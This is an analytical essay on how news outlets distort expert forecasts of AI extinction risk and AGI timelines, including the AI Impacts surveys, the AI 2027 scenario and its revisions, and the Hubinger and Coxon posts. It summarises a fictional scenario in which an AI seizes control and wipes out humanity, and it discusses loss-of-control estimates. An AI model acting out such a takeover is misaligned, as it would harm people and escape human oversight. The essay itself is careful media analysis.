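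However, the claim doesn't depend on those 162 people. In the same survey, 48% of respondents to the general question gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Sundin gives the medians and averages for that question but leaves out the 48%. He correctly points out instead that respondents thought an extremely good outcome was almost twice as likely as an extremely bad one. The same answers could also have supported a reassuring headline, since a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

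Sundin's title claims more than his argument supports. A low response rate can make a survey poor evidence that half of AI researchers hold a belief without showing that they don't hold it. An accurate version would be longer than either side's: "In a 2022 survey that 17% of the invited machine-learning authors answered, about half of the respondents asked this question gave at least a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI and that this will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power."

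### Five percent in the news

AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on social media on 4 January 2024. Its post, which DailyAI reproduced, gave a "median 5% or more" for advanced AI leading to "human extinction or similar". The post served as a press release and presented the main result carefully, identifying the figure as a median and including outcomes less deadly than extinction.

Much of the coverage shortened the finding to a 5% chance of extinction. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents the median answer as if the researchers had agreed on it. The middle half of their answers to the general version of the extinction question spanned 19 percentage points.

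The first sentence of the article also changed the question. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the version of the question about loss of control had a median answer of 10%. The article therefore halved the estimate, but it also described a deadlier outcome, because it mentioned only extinction when the question also covered disempowerment. A coder who could mark each story only as "exaggerated" or "played down" would have trouble classifying this one.

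FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) included "at least" in its headline but omitted it from the text, which stated that almost 58% of respondents "said there's a 5% chance". In the survey, 57.8% gave a probability of 5% *or more* to an extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave at least 10%. The article's wording makes it seem that a majority agreed on a single low number. FOX 9 also left out the assumption that machines will outperform people at everything.

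IFLScience called the 5% figure the "mean prediction", but it was the median. The mean was at least 9% for every version of the question, and between 14% and 19% for the three direct questions. This apparent slip in wording would lead a reader who knows the difference between a mean and a median to think the average estimate was about a third of its actual value.

The *Washington Examiner*'s headline, *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), was more accurate. It makes the risk conditional on superintelligence and includes the words "or greater", yet is of ordinary length. The article also correctly attributes the view to a majority of respondents. "Superintelligence" does not quite match the survey's term, which covers machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people but are not necessarily *far* more capable than the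 best humans. "Extinction" is also narrower than the survey's "extremely bad". Even so, a reader would come away with roughly the right idea.

At least one error began with the researchers. Grace and colleagues write in their paper that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but those percentages include everyone who answered 10% or higher. The difference matters because many respondents answered exactly 10%. AI Impacts' post made the same error ("over 10%"), IFLScience quoted the paper's wording accurately, and the phrase remained in the journal version. Field, summarising the survey in 2025, also wrote of a chance above 10%. As in the Cardiff studies of health news, later writers repeated an exaggeration that they had no obvious reason to suspect.

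### The 42% of chief executives

CNN ran a headline in June 2023 reporting that 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. The Chief Executive Leadership Institute, a group connected with Yale, had polled 119 executives at an online summit. 34% said this could happen in ten years and 8% said five. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they weren't worried.

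The 42% is about 50 people, most of whom run companies that aren't involved in building AI. Their answers are also hard to interpret. The three groups of answers cover every response, so an executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in 30 years had no suitable answer to choose. The word "could", like the phrase "non-zero chance", is also consistent with almost any probability.

The 42% in this headline is a share of chief executives, while the 5% in the later headline about researchers is a probability. Readers who compare the two might wrongly conclude that chief executives are eight times as worried as the people who study AI. The closest comparable figure for researchers is the share who thought an extremely bad outcome possible at all. That was about three-quarters in the 2022 survey, although the question had no deadline and assumed that machines would outperform people at every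 task.

### Objections to the survey itself

Even perfect coverage would not help if the survey's own figures were poor. Later in January 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from three AI researchers. The headline is itself too strong, because the critics worry that the questions and the sample may have biased the results, but none of them shows that the true figure is lower.

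Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and said that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. His objection is a good reason to report that assumption. But the assumption doesn't explain the 5% median, because the three direct questions about extinction didn't include it and their medians were at least as high.

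Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their numbers. He would rather see money spent on studying each risk properly. Grace doesn't really dispute this. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she writes that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and that studying the problem more closely would often be better than acting on the exact figures. She thinks the guesses are still worth collecting because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Whether the median is 5% or 2% hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a lot to a reader who takes the 5% as a measurement.

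Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He called the questions "baseless speculation" because they don't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. He also argued that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Grace told Scientific American that extinction should not be the only subject of surveys but deserves at least one, and that the various concerns about AI together justify being careful. The 2023 survey also covered nearer problems, and respondents agreed more about those, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

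Specifying a mechanism would not necessarily bring the numbers down, either. The version that named one, loss of control, had the highest median.

A related study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues themselves describe, provides better evidence for van Erven's suspicion. College graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

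If AI researchers reacted in the same way, "5%" would mean little more than "unlikely". Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% and wants to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. A millionfold drop is therefore hard to believe for this group, but a smaller effect is quite possible, and Grace and colleagues allow for one in their paper.

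Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the survey's sample, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that the people who answer such emails are more junior or especially keen to make their voices heard. She had ignored her own invitation. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome. But leaving out the ethics conferences could well make the survey unrepresentative of everyone who studies AI.

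The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have chosen to take part because of the extinction questions. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5%. This is probably the best evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the headline figure by responding in large numbers, but it can't rule out every bias because 85% of those invited never answered.

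Some critics also noted that part of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answered that she had written a long piece against the arguments for extinction, and that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think. Readers can inspect the questions and judge for themselves.

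### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

The journal version of the AI Impacts paper was published in October 2025, but its newest survey answers are from October 2023, before most of the progress that might have changed researchers' minds. A reporter who cites it as "a 2025 study" would make those opinions seem two years more recent than they are. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but she was still describing the results of that survey as "coming soon" when the journal version appeared.

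More recent figures come mainly from smaller and less typical groups. The table sets them beside two older ones.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting (88) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at leading AI venues (1,321) | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
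| AI safety leaders at a summit (59) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The first two rows come from a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran at the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions. Its question covered only extinction, which may partly explain the lower numbers. Grace and colleagues quote a wide 95% confidence interval for the AI experts, from 0.49% to 10%, which includes the 5% from their own survey. The interval for the superforecasters stops at 0.75%, so they do seem to have disagreed with the AI experts.

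The 25% figure is the median answer from people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risk. People rarely make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, so a high median is unsurprising. The organisers warned about this selection effect when they published the results. Even in this group, individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

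Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A headline such as "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance of extinction" would badly misreport that answer.

The headline "Experts' extinction estimate jumps from 5% to 25%" would be even worse. Both figures are real and in chronological order, but they come from surveys of different people, so they don't show whether anyone became more worried.

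The effect of selection is even clearer in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, attendees answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the gap from the researchers' 5% partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording, the answer format and AI over the two years between the surveys.

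In Field's 2025 survey, 111 participants rated how far they agreed with various statements. The survey's title includes "P(doom)", but its published results contain no estimate of p(doom) from the participants. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. A newspaper could write an accurate but worrying headline from the first result, or an accurate but reassuring one from the second.

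Those two answers are compatible, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously. But the groups differed sharply. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers rated "overstated" 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Only about 9% of the participants were safety researchers, and the response rate was around 10%. "AI experts" in a report on this survey would therefore mean mostly academics who were willing to answer.

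Personal estimates by well-known researchers vary more than any of these medians, and reporters usually have less information about them. Field contrasts Yampolskiy's near-certainty with the view of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero. In the autumn of 2026, after Hubinger warned of a risk of more than 10% within a decade, Klainerman (2026) listed two higher figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the remark Klainerman cites gives no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore accept the 70% and still think that humanity will very probably survive.

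## How forecasts of arrival dates are reported

An arrival date fits into a headline more easily than a probability does, and reporters can write a second story when the forecaster revises it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pushed back his median forecast for AGI by about two and a half years. In January 2026, several newspapers reported this as a delay to the date on which AI might destroy humanity. They also made the delay look much longer than it was, mostly because reporters compared figures that measured different things.

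### A story that takes place in the most likely year

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming in early 2027 and then its research. Each system helps build a better one, and by December the company has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and its AI wipes out humanity in mid-2030, mainly with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people stay in control.

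In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote two endings for the scenario partly because a single one might have made them seem more confident than they were. They were also unsure that an AI with full control would kill everyone. Lifland put the chance below 50%, and thought many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

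When Kokotajlo and Lifland began drafting *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the story set in 2027 because they still thought it the single most likely year, or close to it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they also kept the year because changing it "would be annoying". He subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible outcomes.

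Some of the early coverage conveyed this uncertainty well. In *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025), the columnist asked Kokotajlo whether life in 2030 would still be recognisable. He said he wasn't sure, but he could imagine most lives staying much the same if people kept AI under control.

### Nine months later

On the last day of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new computer model of AI progress, which gave later dates than before. The *Guardian*'s article about it also ran in the *Irish Examiner*, under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline reports a delay, but the new forecast doesn't estimate when AI may destroy humanity, as the article notes further down.

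Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by stating that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario he co-wrote, OpenBrain doesn't have superintelligence until eight months after that date, and the deaths come in mid-2030, in only one of the two endings. Inc. then reported that the authors were "going back on their predictions".

An Independent headline attributes the claim that AI "could be last technology humanity ever builds" to an expert who "warns in 'doom timeline'". The quotation comes from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who told the newspaper that he disagrees with the timeline, though a reader would naturally take the expert to be one of the forecasters. The headline quotes Barez accurately but omits his condition, that nobody works out how to make such systems safe. He called the likelihood of that outcome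 an open question.

Smaller outlets introduced errors of their own. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) called 2027 a central estimate, which most statisticians would take to mean something like the median. TechCentral.ie wrote that in one version of the scenario AI wipes out humanity by "the mid-2030s". The *Guardian* had written "mid-2030", which is about five years earlier.

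### Three complaints

In late January the AI Futures Project published a reply that named the newspapers and sorted their mistakes into three groups.

The first complaint was that the *Guardian*, Inc. and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. The complaint is plainly right about Inc. The *Mirror* promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", which no forecast with a wide distribution can do. The complaint is weaker against the *Guardian*. Its article, in the version the Irish Examiner ran, mentions that the authors called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. Anyone who read that far would have known that 2027 was not a firm prediction, but would not have known that Kokotajlo's own median was already later.

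The second complaint was about statistics. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Mirror* and the *Washington Post* had compared the old mode with a date from the new model, and the *Post* had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Neither comparison measures how much a forecaster's view changed.

The date from the new model came from a single run, shown on the website, in which every setting took its median value. The model has many settings, such as how fast AI's coding ability is growing, and the forecaster is unsure about each of them. To get a full distribution, the group runs the model many times with settings drawn at random from the plausible range. The date from the single run is neither the mode nor the median of that distribution, and it can differ considerably from the median.

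Suppose, for example, that AI has to pass through two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median settings takes four years. The nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. The single run is three years too early because it leaves out the chance that at least one stage takes six years. Lifland described the same effect in his own forecasts on AXRP. His medians for automated coding and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter.

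The third complaint was that all four newspapers had attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. The model's website showed Lifland's settings by default because he was its first author, and a note in the top left corner explained this, but reporters wrote about Kokotajlo, who is better known. The mistake mattered because the two men's forecasts differ by several years. The *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, whereas Kokotajlo's own median for roughly that milestone was late 2029. The widely reported date of 2034 for superintelligence also came from the single run on Lifland's settings. Lifland told AXRP soon afterwards that his overall median for superintelligence was probably 2036.

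The group emailed the publications it had criticised. By its account only one replied, and that one denied having made a mistake.

### How far the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project keeps a record of its members' median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When a past forecast gave only a year, the group counts it as the middle of that year. Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from mid-2031 to January 2035.

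| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Their most likely year for AGI | 2027, or close to it | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| The two dates most prominent in the news | 2027, the most likely year for automated coding | 2034, superintelligence in one run of the model | 7 years |

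The seven-year figure in the last row comes from comparing two forecasts that differ in milestone, statistic and forecaster. A reporter could defend part of the comparison, because *AI 2027* did have superintelligence arriving in late 2027, which would make the milestone the same for both dates. But the articles mostly introduced 2027 as the year of automated coding, and even with the milestones matched, the old date would be a mode and the new one a run on Lifland's settings. The Independent also described the change as a delay of about three years, which is close to the movement in both medians, but it left readers to choose between the two figures.

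The forecasters really had pushed their dates back by a significant amount. Kokotajlo had cut his chance of AGI by the end of 2027, though Lifland recalled that it was still about 20%. But not all of the change reflected slower progress in AI. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected its old model after outsiders found problems in it. Someone who saw only the new date couldn't tell whether AI was advancing more slowly than expected or the forecasters had fixed their calculations.

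The nine months that made the news are also unrepresentative of the longer record. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching humans by 2040, which the group takes to imply a median somewhere around 2070. His median was about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 from late 2022. It had therefore moved roughly forty years earlier before it moved back by three or four. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Newspapers that report only the last change make both men seem to be retreating from an alarm, though either would have found the forecasts of January 2026 alarming a few years before.

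This kind of distortion can both exaggerate and play down risk. Inc. first exaggerated the old forecast by turning its most likely year for AGI into a fixed date for the end of the world. That made the revision look like an admission of failure, which plays down the new forecast. The new median date for AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything is December 2030, which sounds reassuring only in comparison with "the world will end in April 2027".

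### What the authors contributed

The AI Futures Project is partly responsible for the press's focus on 2027, because it put the year in the title of *AI 2027*, where reporters were most likely to remember it. The first footnote explains that the year was "something like our mode", and the full distributions are in separate supplements. The introduction calls the story a "best guess" and gives the group's goal as "predictive accuracy". Both phrases are compatible with a median of 2028 or 2031, but readers would not infer a later median from them.

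One passage in the main text is confusing. It describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027, and adds that this "represents roughly our median guess". The authors meant the speed of the change once it begins, which they thought could be up to five times slower or faster. A hurried reader could easily conclude that 2027 was the median date, and the wording would support that reading, though the authors later complained about this mistake.

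Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that a project with 2027 in its name should change its name once its lead author expects AGI around 2030. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a longstanding critic of AI forecasts, called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction" and compared it to a Netflix thriller. He meant mainly that the events were implausible, but the comparison also points to a difficulty with the format. A thriller needs one plot, with dates, and has no natural way to show that the author thinks most of the probability lies in other plots.

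Kokotajlo answered in November 2025 that things did seem to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, but that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". By then he usually gave a date around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Later that month the group added a paragraph to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been the modal year. He has since conceded more about the title. The authors had voted on several names, and his favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like". With hindsight, he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

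Lifland told AXRP that the title was one reason people fixed on the date more than the authors had anticipated, but that many readers also came away believing AGI could arrive soon, which was the aim. That is a fair defence of the title as a way to get attention, though it means conceding that the attention went to the least certain part of the work. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that comparing its old and new forecasts was "tricky", because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently.

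The title explains why reporters started from 2027, but not why *Inc.* gave the date as April 2027 or why the *Independent* headlined the forecast with the words of a critic who rejects it.

### The forecasts move earlier again

Three months after the stories about a delay, AI Futures Project reversed much of the delay in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI came forward by about a year and a half. That undid more than half of Kokotajlo's earlier delay and a little under half of Lifland's. They changed their forecasts mainly because AI agents had improved at programming faster than either expected.

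In its 16 August update, its latest on timelines as of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project again moved its dates slightly earlier. The group estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in its April estimate. It also stated explicitly that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. A reporter who compares an August date with an older one should mention this assumption, which the group admits it had previously left unclear.

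The trade site AI Productivity covered the April change in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The article identifies the figures as medians, compares each with the same person's previous median and names the milestone, so these details can evidently fit in a short news item. Its label for the milestone, "AI replaces coders", is less accurate. The group defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work, and a company could reach that point and keep every engineer. Anyone who read only the January stories would still think that the forecasters were moving toward later dates.

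### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in recommendations to the White House science office, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." The company defined such systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described them as working on their own for days or weeks at 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of copies running.

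Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast closely, but its title replaces "powerful AI" with "AGI". Amodei has called the term AGI problematic, and the substitution makes the forecast less ambitious. Someone could cite Jensen Huang's remark that AGI has arrived as proof that a forecast of "AGI" came true, but the remark is not evidence that anyone has built the millions of fast, autonomous Nobel-level researchers in the forecast.

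Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast. Redwood Research points out that "we expect" suggests more than 50%, while elsewhere the company and Amodei used weaker phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean 25%. A journalist who picks one of these phrases for a headline is in effect picking the probability. In its post, Redwood assumes Anthropic meant about 50%, while the post's author estimates around 6%. The author made that estimate in autumn 2025, before the progress that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their timelines. Redwood will not count the forecast as wrong until July 2027.

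Amodei's forecast also reached the public with a different date. Fortune (2025) reported in April that he expected AI to surpass humans "in almost everything" within "two to three years". Counted from the article, that means 2027 or 2028, up to a year or so later than Anthropic's written statement of the month before. But Fortune didn't date the remark, and a phrase like "two to three years" implies a later arrival each time someone repeats it without the original date. Fortune also described Google's view that AGI is "plausible" by 2030 as a slightly longer timeline than those of other labs, although someone who finds 2030 plausible could expect AGI in 2027 or in 2045.

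### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In his best-known forecast, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios ran the interview under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath", which includes the type of work but omits the word "could", the share of jobs, the restriction to entry-level jobs and the time frame.

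"Entry-level" is probably the easiest qualifier to drop without noticing, and omitting it changes the forecast substantially. Suppose a firm has 100 white-collar employees, 20 of them in entry-level jobs. Amodei's forecast would eliminate 10 jobs at that firm, while "half of white-collar jobs" would eliminate 50. The time horizon is just as easy to distort. "Within five years" is faithful to the forecast, but "as soon as next year" gives only the earliest end of its range.

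Amodei's forecast, like Anthropic's statement, gives no probability, so a headline that changes "could" to "will" overstates it by an amount nobody can calculate. Axios also paraphrased the central claim, which leaves later reporters working from Axios's wording instead of Amodei's.

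## What changes when a forecast is reposted, retold or summarised by a machine

In September 2026, tens of millions of people saw two posts on X in which AI researchers wrote that AI could kill everyone. The posts are short, public and dated, so anyone can compare later versions with the originals, much as the Cardiff group compared press releases with papers. Large news outlets mostly repeated the figure correctly. The changes appeared mainly in commentary and in headlines on smaller sites, often above articles that quoted the forecast accurately.

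### The two posts

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September he resigned and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". Further down the thread he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private.

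Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied 83 minutes later, going by the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which reproduced both posts. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

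Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He wrote that his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

| Part of the forecast | Coxon | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view | "The people building AI" | His own |
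| Event | AI kills everyone | AI kills everyone |
| Probability | None, only "could" | More than 10% |
| Horizon | The end of the decade | The next decade, so until about September 2036 |
| Condition | None | None, though he names future superintelligence as the danger |
| Basis | What colleagues say in private | Personal judgement |

Coxon reported other people's beliefs and gave no probability. Hubinger gave one, but for a period more than twice as long. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. Someone who attached Hubinger's 10% to Coxon's deadline would more than double the risk for that period. The real gap could be larger or smaller, since Hubinger gave only a minimum and didn't say how the risk was spread over the years.

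Mixing up the two time horizons is partly understandable, because Hubinger began by calling Coxon correct. It would be fair to report that Hubinger thinks AI *could* kill everyone by 2030, though he didn't give a probability for that.

Hubinger's caveat about present models was in a separate post, so anyone who reposted the first one passed on the 10% figure without it. By the time Zeteo copied the posts, the one with the 10% figure had 40.2 million views, and the Coxon post it answered had 24.1 million.

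### What the headlines kept and changed

The BBC's opening sentence gave "greater than 10%" and "within the next decade", then Hubinger's caveat about current models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduced that sentence, and GDN Online ran almost the same text. The headlines of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* and Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also include both the figure and the decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the figure in its headline but left out the decade.

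Some reports explained the figure as well as repeating it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* said that the number was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* noted that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning. The newsletter had taken the figure from the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, so a forecast can pass through two publications without being distorted.

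Small changes in a headline can reduce a forecast as well as inflate it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the local news site SFist, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%", which presents his minimum as his estimate. The article's first sentence limits the 10% to a future "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had stated no such condition, and adding it implies that the risk with safeguards would be lower than the figure he gave.

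More of the errors made the danger seem closer. The Alaskan radio station 650 KENI replaced ten years with "soon" in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post word for word, including the ten-year horizon, but a few paragraphs later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. She argues that such numbers are hunches and that readers shouldn't trust them, but Hubinger did not give the 2030 forecast she criticises.

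The most distorted headline came from a small site called Auton AI News. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's figure with Coxon's deadline, drops "more than", and attributes the result to Coxon. Neither man made that forecast, yet the article's opening correctly gives Hubinger's name, his figure and the ten-year horizon.

Big outlets also summarised forecasts inaccurately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) began by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Only Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade. The third researcher, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years. Axios printed all three posts at length directly underneath, so readers could check the summary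 against them.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) presented Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs as Coxon's own claim. The change is mild, since Coxon plainly shares their fear, but it removes the most newsworthy part of what he wrote, which is that the fear is common inside the companies. PBS weakened the same sentence by saying that "some" of those working on AI believe it "could threaten human life", a phrase that also covers dangers that would kill only a few people. "Some" may well describe the industry better than Coxon's wording does, because he gave no idea how many people he meant, but it still changes what he wrote.

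Several reports confused who said what. TechSpot (2026) credited Coxon with remarks that Axios quotes from Marks, about "the next few years" and about senior staff being more worried. It also dropped Marks's "similarly bad outcomes", leaving only the end of all human life. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) gave Hubinger's figure without a time limit and said he had made the estimate before Coxon's warning, so its readers would not know that he was replying to a colleague who had just quit.

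Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, put quotation marks around a sentence that combines Coxon's verb with Hubinger's time frame. She correctly reported that Hubinger was staying at Anthropic. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026), a South African report with an editor's byline, called him a former employee in the headline and throughout the text. The error matters because a serving head of alignment who says his employer has no plan takes a professional risk that a former employee would not. The Briefly News headline also puts "shut it down" in quotation marks before his warning, but in the article those words appear only in a TikTok user's joke about billionaires.

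These examples aren't a random sample of the coverage, so they can't provide an error rate, but they do suggest where errors come from. Outlets that copied Hubinger's sentence, directly or secondhand, usually kept the forecast intact. The errors occurred when a writer compressed two people's statements into one line.

### Sharing and clicking

Most of the misleading headlines introduced articles that quoted the posts correctly, so a reader who opened the article had a chance to notice the problem. But many people share links without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links, and estimated that people shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them first. Sharing without clicking was more common for politically extreme content and for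 content that matched the user's own politics.

The Facebook data records totals for groups of users rather than each person's behaviour, and someone may have read the article on the newspaper's own site before sharing it. The 75% is therefore an estimate of sharing without clicking the link on Facebook, not of sharing without reading. It is still high enough that a headline writer should assume many people will see only the headline and never reach Chen's accurate first sentence.

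It is less clear whether more frightening headlines attract more readers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributed the spread of Coxon's thread partly to the rule that "fear sells". *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of that idea, gives it mixed support. It used records from Upworthy, an American site that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The data covered about 105,000 versions of headlines and other story packaging, which visitors saw about 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times.

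Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms. Visitors clicked on about 1.5% of what they saw, so a negative word brought three or four extra clicks for every 10,000 displays. That effect is tiny for one reader, but an editor who tests headlines all day might still act on it.

Robertson and colleagues analysed emotions separately and found that words associated with sadness increased clicks, while words associated with fear slightly reduced them. The tests are more than ten years old, and Upworthy specialised in uplifting stories, so its visitors may have been unusually likely to avoid frightening headlines. Still, the finding suggests that adding "kill us all" to a headline won't always attract more clicks.

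### Retelling in experiments

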